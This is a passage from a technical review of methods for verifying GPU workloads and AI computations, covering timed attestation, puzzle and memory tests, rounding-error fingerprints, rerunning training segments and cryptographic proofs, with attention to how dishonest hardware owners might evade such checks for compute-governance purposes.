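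The answer may also come from another machine. Shankar and colleagues give the example of a games company that uses Genuinity to make sure that players' consoles are running unmodified software. A cheating service could keep one genuine console and have it answer for many modified ones. The test takes seconds, so the delay from forwarding messages hardly matters.

This is a relay attack, and better checksum code does not help against it because the helper can run the genuine code. In their reply, Kennell and Jamieson discuss how to make it harder to extract the key that a console establishes after passing the test. They also accept that their test cannot identify an individual machine. They consider such identification generally unnecessary, but it is essential for an export check.

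Pioneer and SWATT avoid the problem by requiring that the device can communicate only with the verifier during the test. A company can arrange this for the PCs on its own network, but a regulator cannot in a data centre that the suspect controls. *Lightweight Remote Attestation using Physical Functions* (Sadeghi, Schulz and Wachsmann, 2011) describes software attestation as generally vulnerable to network and collusion attacks, and proposes tying the checksum to physical features that identify the device's hardware.

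For SAGE, Ivanov and colleagues suggest testing the fastest GPU in a computer first, so that it cannot help a slower one. To rule out help from GPUs in other computers, they rely on network delay and recommend a test short enough for that delay to stand out. The measured version is rather long for this. Its time limit is 2.3 ms above the average honest time, which is long enough for a signal to travel by fibre to an identical GPU about 230 km away and back. A GPU that calculated 5% faster would gain another 25 ms, so it could be about 2,500 km farther away. A shorter test would reduce this gain, but it would also reduce the delay caused by tampering in the same proportion.

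### When the verifier is far away

SAGE can measure such small differences because the enclave and the GPU are in the same computer. A message between them takes about 500 nanoseconds over PCIe, the standard link between a processor and a GPU. That is about 1/400 of the 0.2 ms gap between the time limit and the fastest altered run.

Over the internet, delays can easily vary by several milliseconds, far more than that gap. Under Pioneer's formula, the test should therefore run longer. If the possible saving $a$ rose from 0.25 ms to 10 ms, the program would need about 40 times as many passes, and the run would grow from about 49 ms to 2 seconds. But a helper that was 10% faster would then save 0.2 seconds, so it could be anywhere on Earth, as with Tee and Happel's fingerprints. A distant verifier needs a long test to detect tampering and a short one to detect a helper, so no test length is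 safe unless helpers can be ruled out some other way.

SAGE keeps the verifier's software in an enclave beside the GPU, and the distant user checks the enclave instead. The user must therefore trust the enclave's attestation, which relies on a secret key in the Intel processor. Ivanov and colleagues present independence from hardware secrets as an advantage of their approach. This is true of the GPU, but a distant user still depends on the processor's key. Ivanov and colleagues also exclude physical attacks on SGX and on the GPU chip, which a hostile owner could attempt.

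They also assume the GPU's driver, the software that sends commands to the GPU, is trustworthy. In the prototype, the driver runs outside the enclave, on a computer whose operating system the adversary may control. The researchers leave moving the driver into the enclave to future work.

After a successful check, SAGE is meant to guarantee that the user's program runs unaltered until it finishes, but the GPU needs a new check before the next program.

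Researchers have since developed both software-only methods and alternatives to them. El Defrawy, Francillon and colleagues (2012) wrote that software-only methods lacked concrete security guarantees, and designed a scheme called SMART for devices too cheap to have a security processor. Surminski, Niesler and colleagues returned to software in *RealSWATT*, which remotely checks devices that must also meet strict deadlines, such as factory and medical equipment.

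Seshadri and colleagues had already suggested a compromise in 2005. A security chip inside the PC could send the challenge, time the answer locally and sign the result for a distant verifier. Network delay would then not affect the measurement. But the security chips of the time could not start such a test themselves, and the verifier would have to trust the chip's key, which a purely software-based check was supposed to make unnecessary.

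## Timed puzzles and memory tests on GPUs

SAGE tests whether a GPU is running particular code. A cruder test, which doesn't require knowing the code, measures how much of the GPU is free. If a verifier sends enough work to fill the whole chip and the right answer comes back on time, the chip can't have been doing much else.

Storage researchers had already used response times to work out what hardware a provider was using. *How to Tell if Your Cloud Files Are Vulnerable to Drive Crashes* (Bowers, van Dijk and colleagues, 2011) describes a way to check that a cloud provider spreads a file over several hard drives, so that the file survives if one fails. The paper explains the idea with a pizza shop that claims to have two ovens, each able to bake two pizzas every ten minutes. Two dozen pizzas take two hours in one oven but only one hour in two. If the order arrives after an hour and twenty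 minutes, including a fifteen-minute drive, the shop must have a second oven. Ordering unusual toppings keeps the shop from reheating old pizzas, just as an unpredictable challenge keeps a prover from preparing its answer in advance.

In the real test, the client requests one randomly chosen block from each drive. The contents of those blocks determine which blocks come next, so the server can't rearrange the reads to save time. The test could distinguish a system with four drives from one with three in under half a second. It fails if the provider uses faster storage than the client assumes. Bowers and colleagues accept this because a provider trying to save money would be unlikely to buy expensive drives to pass the test. They consider protection against a malicious provider technically infeasible.

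### Four levels of trust

Monfared and colleagues apply the same approach to GPUs, where the suspect may be malicious and well funded. They distinguish four settings by how much of the equipment the verifier can trust.

| Setting | Computer containing the GPU | GPU | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing trusted | May be altered | May be altered | Every measurement made on site |
| Enclave only | A sealed-off program sends challenges and records replies | May be altered | What the GPU really does |
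| Confidential computing | Part of the maker's secure channel | Part of the same channel | How much of the chip is in use, and for what |
| Trusted computer | Secure, for example tamper-resistant | May be altered | Whatever the GPU reports about itself |

SAGE belongs in the enclave-only setting. Monfared and colleagues focus on the setting in which nothing is trusted, because researchers have repeatedly broken enclaves and Nvidia's confidential computing does not cover advanced physical attacks. The verifier can then rely only on its own clock and on whether the answers are correct. For some tests the team also recorded computing time on the GPU itself, but a verifier who trusts nothing on site could not use that measurement.

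### Hash puzzles

The first of their four tests resembles the puzzles that secure some cryptocurrencies, known as proof of work. The verifier sends a random value, called a salt, and a timestamp. The GPU combines the salt with one input $x$ after another until it finds a hash below a target:

$$H(\text{salt} \,\|\, x) < \text{target}.$$

Trial and error is the fastest known way to solve the puzzle, but the verifier needs only one hash to check the answer. Monfared and colleagues use Argon2id, a hash function that needs a lot of memory for each attempt. This occupies the GPU's memory as well as its processors, and makes the puzzle inefficient to solve on other kinds of hardware.

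Luck strongly affects how long a puzzle takes. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and the GPU makes $R$ attempts per second, the time to a solution follows an exponential distribution with an average of $1/(Rp)$. If a GPU working only on the puzzle averages 10 seconds, it will take more than 20 seconds about 14% of the time. If half its capacity is used for another job, it will still finish within 10 seconds about 39% of the time.

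The verifier therefore has to add up the times of many puzzles. Let $S_n$ be the total for $n$ solutions, $\lambda_{\min}$ the lowest acceptable number of solutions per second, and $t_0$ the network and processing delay for each puzzle. The verifier accepts if

$$S_n \le \frac{\chi^2_{2n,\,1-\alpha}}{2\lambda_{\min}} + n\,t_0,$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of barely adequate GPUs that it is willing to reject by mistake, and $\chi^2$ is a value from a standard statistical table. The paper recommends at least about 20 solutions. With 20 solutions, an average of 10 seconds and $\alpha = 5\%$, the limit is about 279 seconds plus the delays. A GPU with half its capacity diverted then passes about 7% of the time, but one with a tenth diverted passes about 87% of the time. Detecting the smaller diversion with 95% reliability would take roughly 1,000 solutions, or nearly three hours of uninterrupted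 puzzles.

The paper's outline of the procedure uses a simpler rule, which accepts the GPU if its average time is no longer than the expected average. For hash puzzles, almost half the time, this rule would reject a GPU working at the minimum acceptable rate.

Monfared and colleagues tested the puzzles on a T4, a relatively small data-centre GPU. The times of 1,000 solutions followed the expected distribution. They then collected 300 solutions with the GPU otherwise idle, 300 with a small language model taking up about 2 GB of its memory, and 300 with a larger model taking up about 9 GB. The small model slowed puzzle-solving moderately, and the larger one slowed it more.

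Late answers may mean that another job is using the chip, that the owner has passed the puzzle to a weaker machine, or that a short series of puzzles happened to take longer than usual to solve.

### Delay functions

The second test removes most of the luck. The verifier sends fresh random values, from which the GPU derives a starting number $g$ and a number of steps $T$. The GPU then squares $g$ repeatedly, keeping only the remainder after division by a large number $N$, to obtain

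$$y = g^{2^T} \bmod N.$$

Each squaring needs the result of the one before, so extra processors can't speed up a single calculation. Anyone who knows the prime factors of $N$ can take a shortcut, so the prover must not know them. The verifier sends hundreds of these puzzles at once to occupy a whole GPU.

The GPU also returns a short proof of each answer. A hash determines a prime number $q$, and the GPU divides $2^T$ by $q$ to get a whole number $w$ and a remainder $r$. The proof is $\pi = g^w \bmod N$, and the verifier checks that

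$$\pi^q\, g^r \equiv y \pmod N.$$

This works because $qw + r = 2^T$. For example, if $T = 3$ and $q = 3$, $2^T = 8$, $w = 2$ and $r = 2$. The proof is $g^2$, and the verifier calculates $(g^2)^3 \cdot g^2 = g^8$, which is the right answer. In the experiments with other work on the GPU, $T$ was about a million, so the verifier replaced about a million squarings with a few much shorter calculations. It can also combine the proofs of many puzzles into one equation.

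On the T4, Monfared and colleagues ran 256 puzzles at once and took 100 measurements at each difficulty. The times grew almost in proportion to the number of steps and varied far less than those of the hash puzzles, so a verifier would need fewer answers to notice a delay. Language models running on the same GPU again changed the response times. The models included the two from the hash-puzzle test and a version of Llama 2 that took up about 12 GB.

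This test measures the wrong part of the chip for much AI work. The squarings run on a GPU's general-purpose cores, but language models do over 90% of their arithmetic as matrix multiplication, which modern GPUs handle in specialised circuits called tensor cores. How much running a model delays the squarings therefore depends on which circuits its software uses.

### Matrix products and Freivalds' test

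The third test occupies the tensor cores. The GPU generates two large matrices $A$ and $B$ from the verifier's random seed, multiplies them to get $C$, and hashes $C$ together with the seed. If the hash is below a threshold, the GPU has solved the puzzle and sends back $C$. Otherwise it derives a new seed from the old one and tries again. Each attempt succeeds with probability $2^{-d}$ at difficulty $d$, so the number of attempts depends on luck as much as it does in the hash puzzles.

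Multiplying two $n \times n$ matrices in the ordinary way takes about $2n^3$ operations. If the verifier had to repeat the multiplication, it would need a powerful GPU of its own. A method that Rusins Freivalds published in 1977 avoids this. The verifier picks a random vector $r$ of zeros and ones and checks whether

$$A(Br) = Cr.$$

Calculating $Br$ first means that the verifier only ever multiplies a matrix by a vector, which takes about $2n^2$ operations. Take

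$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix},\quad B=\begin{pmatrix}5&6\\7&8\end{pmatrix},\quad C=\begin{pmatrix}19&22\\43&51\end{pmatrix}.$$

The last entry of $C$ is wrong and should be 50. If $r = (0,1)$, then $Br = (6,8)$ and $A(Br) = (22,50)$, but $Cr = (22,51)$, which reveals the error. If $r = (1,0)$, then $A(Br)$ and $Cr$ both equal $(19,43)$ and the error goes unnoticed. Two of the four possible vectors reveal it.

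For any wrong product, a random vector of this kind reveals the error at least half the time. Monfared and colleagues use five rounds, so the chance of missing an error is at most $(1/2)^5$, or 1 in 32. The verifier must choose the vectors after it receives $C$, because a prover who knew them could construct a wrong matrix that passes.

In the experiments, $n$ was 32,768. One multiplication at that size takes about 70 trillion operations, whereas five rounds of checking take about 32 billion, roughly 2,200 times fewer. The difference in running time is smaller, because multiplying a matrix by a single vector spends most of its time fetching numbers from memory. *Kernel Contracts* (2026) measured ten rounds of the test on three kinds of chip. Checking one vector at a time took 3–12% as long as the multiplication for matrices with $n$ of at least 16,384, compared with the roughly 0.2% predicted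 from operation counts. For small matrices, it took 2 to 29 times as long as the multiplication. Checking all ten vectors together is faster.

The verifier also has to receive $C$. At four bytes per entry, a matrix of this size is 4.3 GB and takes about 3.4 seconds to send at 10 gigabits per second. The verifier would have to exclude that time from the measurement, perhaps by having the GPU send a hash of $C$ first.

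A 1 in 32 chance of missing an error is rather high for a single answer, but extra rounds take little computation. Ten rounds in total reduce the chance to about 1 in 1,000, and twenty to about 1 in a million. The verifier can also reduce it by choosing random numbers from a wider range than zero and one. *Maverick* (2026) uses the test to check language-model calculations done by another machine. According to the paper, one round in a finite number system with $|\mathbb{F}|$ elements misses an error with probability at most $1/|\mathbb{F}|$. Arithmetic modulo a prime near two billion would therefore reduce the chance to about 1 in two billion in a single round.

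Those guarantees require exact arithmetic. Tensor cores usually round their results, so $A(Br)$ and $Cr$ can differ slightly even when the GPU has computed correctly. Monfared and colleagues suggest accepting differences below a small tolerance, but this also lets through errors that stay below it. They mention exact arithmetic modulo a prime as the alternative, but that would make the puzzle less like ordinary AI work.

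The test can also check parts of a real neural network. *Slalom* (2018) used it to let a secure enclave check network layers calculated by a faster but untrusted processor. The test saves work only when the processor multiplies a matrix by many vectors at once. *Maverick* explains that checking the answer for a single vector takes as much computation as calculating it.

Monfared and colleagues ran their matrix puzzles on an H100. Running language models on the same GPU delayed the answers, and models that used the tensor cores more heavily caused longer delays. At difficulty 10, the level used for this comparison, a solution takes 1,024 matrix multiplications on average. NVIDIA (2022) lists the H100's peak speed as about 1,000 trillion operations per second for this kind of arithmetic, so an average solution would take at least 72 seconds. A few milliseconds of network delay hardly matter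 in such a long test, but this also means that an H100 on another continent could answer instead.

The paper describes the matrix puzzle's resistance to outsourcing (passing the work to another machine) as "very high" in its text but "Medium" in its comparison table. The lower rating seems more realistic because another GPU of the same model could keep up, although an ordinary processor could not.

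### Data that must stay in GPU memory

The fourth test checks what is in the GPU's memory. Before the test, the verifier fills a large part of that memory with incompressible random data. Then, without warning, it sends fresh nonces. The GPU reads the stored data in an unpredictable order, combines it with the nonces in a keyed hash, and returns a single short result. The verifier checks that the result is correct and arrived on time.

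If the owner has moved the data out to make room for something else, the GPU has to fetch it from the computer's main memory over a slower link. The added delay is roughly

$$\Delta T \approx \frac{S}{B},$$

where $S$ is the amount of data and $B$ is the speed of the link. In the main experiment, the data took up 60 GB of an H100's memory. NVIDIA gives the speed of PCIe Gen 5, the H100's link to the rest of the computer, as 64 GB per second in each direction. Fetching all 60 GB would therefore take about 0.94 seconds, compared with 0.02 seconds from the GPU's own memory at 3,000 GB per second.

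Monfared and colleagues made 550 measurements and found a response-time gap of more than 350 ms between data held in GPU memory and data held in main memory. They call the two cases "trivial to distinguish". At its published speed, though, the link can transfer only about 22 GB in 350 ms. If the true gap was close to 350 ms, the GPU probably did not fetch the whole block over the link during each test, and the formula overstates how sensitive the test is.

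Even 350 ms is much longer than the usual variation in internet delays, so this test suits a distant verifier better than SAGE, whose margin is 0.2 ms. The team sent its challenges through the ordinary network of a Google cloud service. The researchers could still distinguish the two cases when they ran the test remotely and when the GPU had read the data shortly beforehand. The margin is smaller if only some of the data has moved, since each gigabyte adds about 16 ms by the formula.

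The gap also depends on where the missing data is. Monfared and colleagues note that it might come over NVLink, Nvidia's faster connection between GPUs, rather than PCIe. Nvidia gives the total speed of NVLink on the H100 as 900 GB per second, or 450 in each direction. Moving 60 GB in one direction would take about 0.13 seconds, so a time limit based on PCIe would be too generous for a computer with several linked GPUs.

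In a further experiment, the H100 ran language models while it held the 60 GB of data. An H100 has 80 GB of memory, so at most 20 GB remained for the models. Qwen2.5-72B has 72 billion parameters, which take 36 GB even at four bits each. Running it pushed some of the test data into main memory, and the answers to the memory test came visibly later than with smaller models. An owner could instead keep the data in place and move parts of the model out, but the model would then run much more slowly.

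The verifier sends each challenge after a random wait of up to two minutes, and an owner who moved the data out of GPU memory between challenges would have to load it back before the next one. An answer on time is evidence that the data was in GPU memory at that moment, while a late answer suggests that something else needed the memory.

To check the result of this test, the verifier needs its own copy of the data and has to repeat the hashing, though it has no time limit. For a thousand GPUs with different data, the copies would take up 60,000 GB.

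### What the tests cost

Monfared and colleagues compared all four tests over ten minutes while language models ran continuously on the GPU. The hash, delay and matrix puzzles also ran continuously. They noticeably raised the GPU's average power use, took up a significant amount of its memory and competed with the models for its use. The memory test ran about once a minute on average and had a negligible effect on power use and on how fast the models produced text.

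That comparison understates how much the memory test can disrupt the owner's work. Reserving 60 GB on an H100 takes up three quarters of its memory. A company that runs small models may not mind, but one that needs the full 80 GB would have to buy more GPUs or stop using its larger models. Reserving a smaller block would interfere less but leave more memory free for undeclared work.

The verifier can save power by sending the continuous puzzles less often or making them easier, but it then learns about less of the GPU's time or capacity. An honest customer's declared work also slows the puzzles, so the verifier would need to know how much delay that work normally causes before it could recognise an additional, undeclared job.

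### Rounding errors as a signature

Monfared and colleagues propose a signature based on rounding errors, which is meant to keep the owner from answering the memory test with a different kind of chip. Computers store most numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. On a calculator that keeps only three digits, adding 0.4 to 100 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. But adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and adding that to 100 rounds to 101.

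Different GPU models divide large calculations differently, so they round at different points. Wimbauer, Möller and colleagues give a simple example in *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models* (2026). Adding 10,000 products of 0.02 and 0.005 should give exactly 1, but an A100 gives 0.99999994 and an H100 gives 0.99999905.

In the scheme by Monfared and colleagues, the GPU runs a fixed series of neural-network layers several times, with the data arranged differently each time. It hashes the small differences between the results into a short identifier. The identifier determines a mask that changes every block of the test data, so a GPU of the wrong model should produce the wrong final answer or take longer to produce the right one.

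The signature identifies a GPU model, such as the H100, but not an individual GPU. Two H100s with the same software should give the same result, so the owner can forward the test to another H100. Monfared and colleagues accept this in their threat model, but an export regulator could not, because it has to expect decoy GPUs of the same model. Monfared and colleagues also describe the mask as "not a secure binding" between the answer and the hardware.

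Other research partly supports the idea that rounding errors reveal the GPU model. Zhang and Foerster (2024), in *Hardware and Software Platform Inference*, distinguished between GPU types with 83.9–100% accuracy when they had full access to the AI model running on them. Without that access, their accuracy was at most about three times that of random guessing.

Wimbauer and colleagues identified GPU types using only the text that language models produced. They tested three models on 30 combinations of hardware and software, which included three types of GPU. When the models always chose the most likely next word, the method identified the GPU type every time. When the models chose words partly at random, average accuracy fell to 78% at a low level of randomness and 58% at the highest level tested, compared with 33% for guessing. The perfect score is less impressive than it sounds, because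 the method already had answers from every combination and only had to match them.

The same study could also identify the software that ran the models, so a hardware signature based on rounding errors may change when the owner updates the software, even if the chip stays the same. *Causes and Effects of Unanticipated Numerical Deviations in Neural Network Inference Frameworks* (Schlögl, Hofer and Böhme, 2023) compared 75 platforms and found that results sometimes varied even on a single one. A hash changes completely if one digit of its input changes, so even a tiny variation could make a genuine GPU fail. The verifier would have to fix the software version and use only calculations that always give the same result.

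Alpay and Alpay, who fingerprinted GPUs by memory timing, also used such timings to identify a GPU's model. In a V100, the memory behaved as a single area. In an H200, the processors fell into two groups of 66, and reading from the other group's part of the memory took 31 extra clock cycles. A B200 had two groups of 74 and a 30-cycle delay. These patterns fit the chips' known designs and don't depend on rounding. But the researchers tested only one rented GPU of each model, so they could not show how much the pattern varies between GPUs of the same model.

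### What the GPU is busy with

Suppose a company declares that a GPU is running a certain language model, and the answers to the matrix puzzles arrive as late as the verifier expects. The delay is consistent with the declaration, but another model of similar size could also cause it, as might a training run or a scientific simulation. A late answer to the memory test may likewise show that something large has displaced the test data, but the verifier can't tell what it is.

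On-time answers are more informative because they limit how much other work the GPU could have been doing. They are therefore better evidence that a GPU is not running a large undeclared model than that it is running a declared one. Even that conclusion holds only if the GPU answered the puzzle itself.

Monfared and colleagues describe their measurements as "heuristic indicators of usage", not proofs. They did not measure how often the tests would wrongly flag an honest owner or miss a dishonest one, and they leave the design of a complete protocol to future work. Their experiments show clearly that large AI models delay the puzzles on the two types of GPU they tested. The experiments provide much less evidence about the setting the paper set out to address, in which the owner controls both the computer and the GPU and is trying to pass the tests.

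Electrical measurements can reveal more about the type of work. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded 23.4 hours of a GPU's supply current with a coil around the cable. A program learned the normal patterns of the permitted work (idling and running finished models). It then flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows in which the GPU was training a model, including training disguised in five ways. The program needed no examples of forbidden work, but it needed a complete record of permitted work. When Kimpson left idling out of the record, the program raised an alarm during 99.97% of idle time.

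This method needs a sensor at the site, which somebody has to protect from the owner. It can distinguish training from running a finished model, but the experiment does not show that it can tell one finished model from another. To confirm that a GPU ran the declared model, a verifier would have to repeat some of the real work and compare the results.

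## Repeating part of the computation, and what each check costs

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposes a way to check large training runs by repeating parts of them, based on an earlier method called Proof-of-Learning. It works roughly as follows:

1. During training, the prover regularly saves the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Each saved copy is a checkpoint. The checkpoints, the training data in order, the settings and the random seeds form a transcript.
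2. The prover sends the verifier a hash of each part of the transcript. Like the commitment in Brands and Chaum's protocol, the hashes keep the contents secret but stop the prover from changing them later.
3. The verifier picks some segments at random. A segment is the stretch of training between two neighbouring checkpoints.
4. The prover loads the checkpoints and data for those segments onto a trusted cluster, a small group of chips that both sides trust. The cluster confirms that they match the hashes.
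5. The cluster repeats the training from one checkpoint and compares its result with the next.

For a finished model, the prover commits to the weights, the prompts and the answers, and the verifier reruns a random sample of the prompts. In both cases the verifier has to choose what to rerun after the prover has committed, because a prover that knew the choice in advance could do that part honestly and invent the rest.

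### How much to repeat

If the verifier picks each segment with probability $p$, it misses any one false segment with probability $1-p$. If $m$ segments are false, the chance of picking at least one is

$$1-(1-p)^m.$$

With $p$ = 1% and $m$ = 300, this is $1-0.99^{300}$, or about 95%. With 30 false segments it is 26%, and with one it is 1%.

Saving checkpoints more often improves the verifier's odds of catching a false segment without increasing the amount of computation it repeats. Suppose 1% of a training run is false and the verifier repeats 1% of the run. If the run has 1,000 segments, 10 are false, and the verifier has a 10% chance of picking at least one of them. If it has 30,000 segments, 300 are false and the chance rises to 95%, but the prover has to store 30 times as many checkpoints. Shavit notes that one checkpoint may take up terabytes, so 30,000 could fill tens of petabytes.

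The formula also assumes that rerunning a false segment always exposes it. If rerunning exposes it only half the time, the 95% chance of detection falls to 78%.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe a forgery that random sampling is likely to miss. The prover splices together parts of different training runs and presents them as one run. Every segment is genuine except those at the joins, and there may be only one or two of those. In addition to sampling, they suggest checking every segment with a test that takes little compute, such as looking for sudden jumps in how much the weights change.

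### Why honest reruns differ

Because of rounding, a GPU's results depend on the order in which it adds numbers. The software chooses an order to suit the chip, the size of the calculation and the number of other requests the GPU is handling. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which a model with 235 billion parameters gave 80 different answers when it ran the same prompt 1,000 times, even though it always chose the most likely next word.

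Changing the chip adds more variation. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) explains that tensor cores in different generations of Nvidia GPUs keep different numbers of digits in their intermediate results. *EigenAI* (2026) concludes that exact repetition requires limiting a service to one GPU architecture.

A verifier can allow for such differences by setting a tolerance. In Proof-of-Learning, it accepts a declared checkpoint $W$ if the rerun's result $W'$ is close enough:

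$$\lVert W - W' \rVert_2 < \varepsilon.$$

Small differences build up during training, so longer segments need a larger tolerance $\varepsilon$. But a tolerance also makes forgery easier, and Shavit cites later papers in which forged transcripts passed the original check.

The other approach is to make both sides add in the same order. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) does this with a software library called RepOps. Multiplying two matrices involves many separate sums. With RepOps, the GPU still computes many sums at once, but it adds the terms within each sum one after another. Different GPUs then produce identical results, down to the last bit. The table shows how much longer RepOps takes than standard software.

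| Model | GPU | Extra time to run the model | Extra time to train it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT (66 million parameters) | T4 | 74% | 258% |
| DistilBERT | A100, 40 GB | 84% | 312% |
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | T4 | 218% | 374% |
| Llama, 1 billion | A100, 40 GB | 58% | 67% |
| Llama, 8 billion | A100, 80 GB | 98% | 126% (fine-tuning only) |

Arun and colleagues conclude that the method works much better for the larger Llama models than for DistilBERT. Their figures support this only for some pairings of model and GPU. On the T4, the 1-billion-parameter model did worse than DistilBERT. RepOps handles only 32-bit arithmetic on a single GPU. Developers train large models on thousands of GPUs with lower-precision numbers, which is much faster, so switching to RepOps would probably slow them down more than the table shows.

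*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) describes a different way to get exact agreement. The prover calculates at higher precision than it needs, rounds the intermediate results and records which way it rounded the close cases, so that the verifier can round them the same way. This gave identical results on three types of Nvidia GPU for a language model with 117 million parameters. According to Arun and colleagues, the method makes training 20–40% slower, and the rounding records take up 18 MB per training step for a model with 1.5 billion parameters. A run of 100,000 steps would produce 1.8 TB of records.

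In *Hawkeye*, Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026) worked out how Nvidia's tensor cores round and in what order they add, then wrote software that reproduces their matrix multiplications on an ordinary processor. The software's results matched the GPU's exactly in every test, across three GPU architectures and with both 16-bit and 8-bit numbers. A verifier could therefore check the prover's work without owning the same GPUs, and the prover would not have to change its computation. But ordinary processors are far slower at this work, so the method suits small samples better than long stretches of training.

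For finished models, Baker and colleagues suggest converting the weights to whole numbers, which add up to the same total in any order. They also point out that Google DeepMind trained the first Gemini models on fully repeatable infrastructure, so exact reruns seem possible at very large scale, at least on Google's own chips. *OVIG* (2026) still considers exact reruns difficult to use in training systems optimised for speed.

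### Forged transcripts and disputes

A false transcript can pass a rerun. In Shavit's simplest example, the prover claims that the weights an inspector found were the random starting point, before any training. The verifier can prevent this by requiring every run to start from weights generated from a short random seed.

Baker and colleagues list more elaborate forgeries. In one, a program that supposedly trains a model instead loads finished weights hidden in the "training data". Others depend on a carefully arranged sequence of data, so the verifier can defeat them by requiring a random order. In 2023, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed another test, which checks whether each checkpoint has memorised the data it supposedly saw most recently.

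A random order can't be used in reinforcement learning when the model generates its own training data during training. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have done only limited testing of these defences and that someone may find new forgeries. Shavit leaves a provably secure check as an open problem. He suggests that verifiers keep some of their tests secret, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does, so that forgers can't prepare for them.

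Arun and colleagues avoid both sampling and tolerances by giving the same job to two companies. If the final hashes match, the customer accepts the result. If they differ, a referee finds where the calculations first diverged. In a run of a million steps, each company could send hashes of 100 checkpoints, 10,000 steps apart. The referee finds the first mismatch, and the companies repeat only the 10,000 steps before it, this time with checkpoints every 100 steps. After three rounds, the referee has narrowed the dispute to a single step. It then compares hashes of the individual operations in that step and recalculates the first operation whose hashes differ.

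The referee needs about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model. The companies repeat about 1% of the run and store several terabytes of checkpoints for a model with 8 billion parameters. Using 20 checkpoints per round instead of 100 reduces storage to a few hundred gigabytes but means repeating up to 6% of the run.

The customer gets the right result if at least one of the two companies is honest, but pays for the whole computation twice, and both companies have to use fixed-order arithmetic. For the 1-billion-parameter Llama on an A100, training would cost about 3.3 times as much as usual. This arrangement may suit someone who rents computers from strangers. It works less well for a treaty, because a state would have to give its model and data to a second company, and a company under that state's control might confirm a false result.

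### Checking a model's answers

Verifying an answer takes less work than writing it. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, but it can process a finished text in a single pass. Karvonen and colleagues say the single pass is often three to five times as fast as writing the text.

In *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025), the provider saves a small fingerprint while the model writes. After every 32 tokens, the software takes the 128 largest values from the model's last hidden layer, the final set of intermediate results before it chooses a token. It uses the largest values because rounding affects them least, and stores them as the coefficients of a polynomial in 258 bytes. The verifier runs the declared model over the finished text and compares its own values with the provider's.

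The check first compares each value's exponent, the power of two that sets its rough size. It fails if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ, or if the values with matching exponents differ too much in their finer digits. In tests with several types of GPU and software, honest providers never had more than 28 mismatched exponents. Using the wrong model caused at least 125, and secretly adding instructions to the prompt caused at least 67. The method made no errors in these tests, but Ong and colleagues chose the limits after examining error statistics from the same experiments, so the result is weak evidence about how often rare errors would occur.

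The fingerprint adds about 0.26 ms and 8 bytes per token, and checking it took 81 ms for a model with 13 billion parameters. The method can't reliably detect slight changes to the model or some kinds of arithmetic that take less compute. It also can't show which model wrote the text. A provider could have a small model write the answer, then run the declared model over it once to produce a valid fingerprint. At the speeds above, that pass would take a fifth to a third as long as writing the answer with the declared model.

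Karvonen and colleagues close this gap by also checking how the model chose each token. Most language-model software adds random noise to the score of every possible next token and picks the highest total. If the provider and the verifier use the same random seed, they add the same noise and should pick the same token, apart from rounding. When the picks differ, the verifier calculates the gap

$$\delta = (\ell_{\hat t} + T g_{\hat t}) - (\ell_{t^*} + T g_{t^*}),$$

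where $\ell$ is the model's score for a token, $g$ is the noise and $T$ is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice is. The verifier's pick is $\hat t$ and the provider's is $t^*$. If the verifier's totals are 12.31 for "river" and 12.29 for "stream", and the provider wrote "stream", the gap is 0.02 and rounding could explain it. A gap of 3 would be suspicious.

Honest providers matched the verifier on more than 98% of tokens, but a slightly altered model often matches on more than 95%, so the verifier has to combine evidence from many tokens. After 300 tokens, the test could almost perfectly distinguish the declared model from a cheaper version with 4-bit weights. Detecting subtler shortcuts took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens.

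Differences between GPUs made the test less sensitive. With one 30-billion-parameter model, outputs from honest runs on A100s and H200s varied so much that the standard score couldn't reliably detect when the temperature was 1.1 instead of 1.0. Giving more weight to rare, large gaps solved this.

The test adds no work for the provider beyond sharing the seed and the method of choosing tokens. Without a shared seed, a customer can still test the model by setting the temperature to zero, which removes the randomness, but a dishonest provider could run the right model only for those requests. Either way, the verifier needs the model's weights, so an ordinary customer can check only open models.

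### Cryptographic proofs

A cryptographic proof of computation would let a verifier confirm a result without repeating the work. With a zero-knowledge proof, the prover could also keep the model and data secret. But Arun and colleagues estimate that producing a proof takes at least 10,000 times the computing resources of the computation itself. For a small network with 125 million parameters, proving a single pass takes over a minute, and proving one training step takes about 15 minutes.

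A 2024 system called zkLLM needed 986 seconds for one stage and 803 seconds for another to prove a single pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. Ong and colleagues describe the 803 seconds as the time to check the proof, whereas Karvonen and colleagues describe it as the time to produce the proof. Ong and colleagues calculate that a 2,000-token answer would take 23 days for the first stage and 18 days for the second.

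That estimate assumes a separate proof for every token. One proof of a single pass over the finished text might be enough. Even so, 803 seconds is about 10,000 times the 81 ms that TOPLOC took to check a model of the same size.

The computation needed for such proofs may have fallen since then, but *OVIG*, from June 2026, still calls them computationally demanding and hard to use at scale for routine training. Ansari also ranks cryptographic proof of training among the least mature of 20 mechanisms for governing AI hardware, although treaties would need it most.

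### What a matching result leaves open

Even if every repeated segment matches, a company could have done the training on undeclared chips in another country. Rounding errors can sometimes reveal the type of GPU, but fixed-order arithmetic removes that clue by making different GPUs produce the same results.

The verifier also doesn't learn what else the company's chips did. Baker and colleagues propose to find out by compute accounting, which compares the declared work with the total time for which the chips were active. The time that the declared work explains is

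$$\text{chip-hours} = \frac{\text{declared operations}}{\text{peak operations per hour} \times \text{utilisation}},$$

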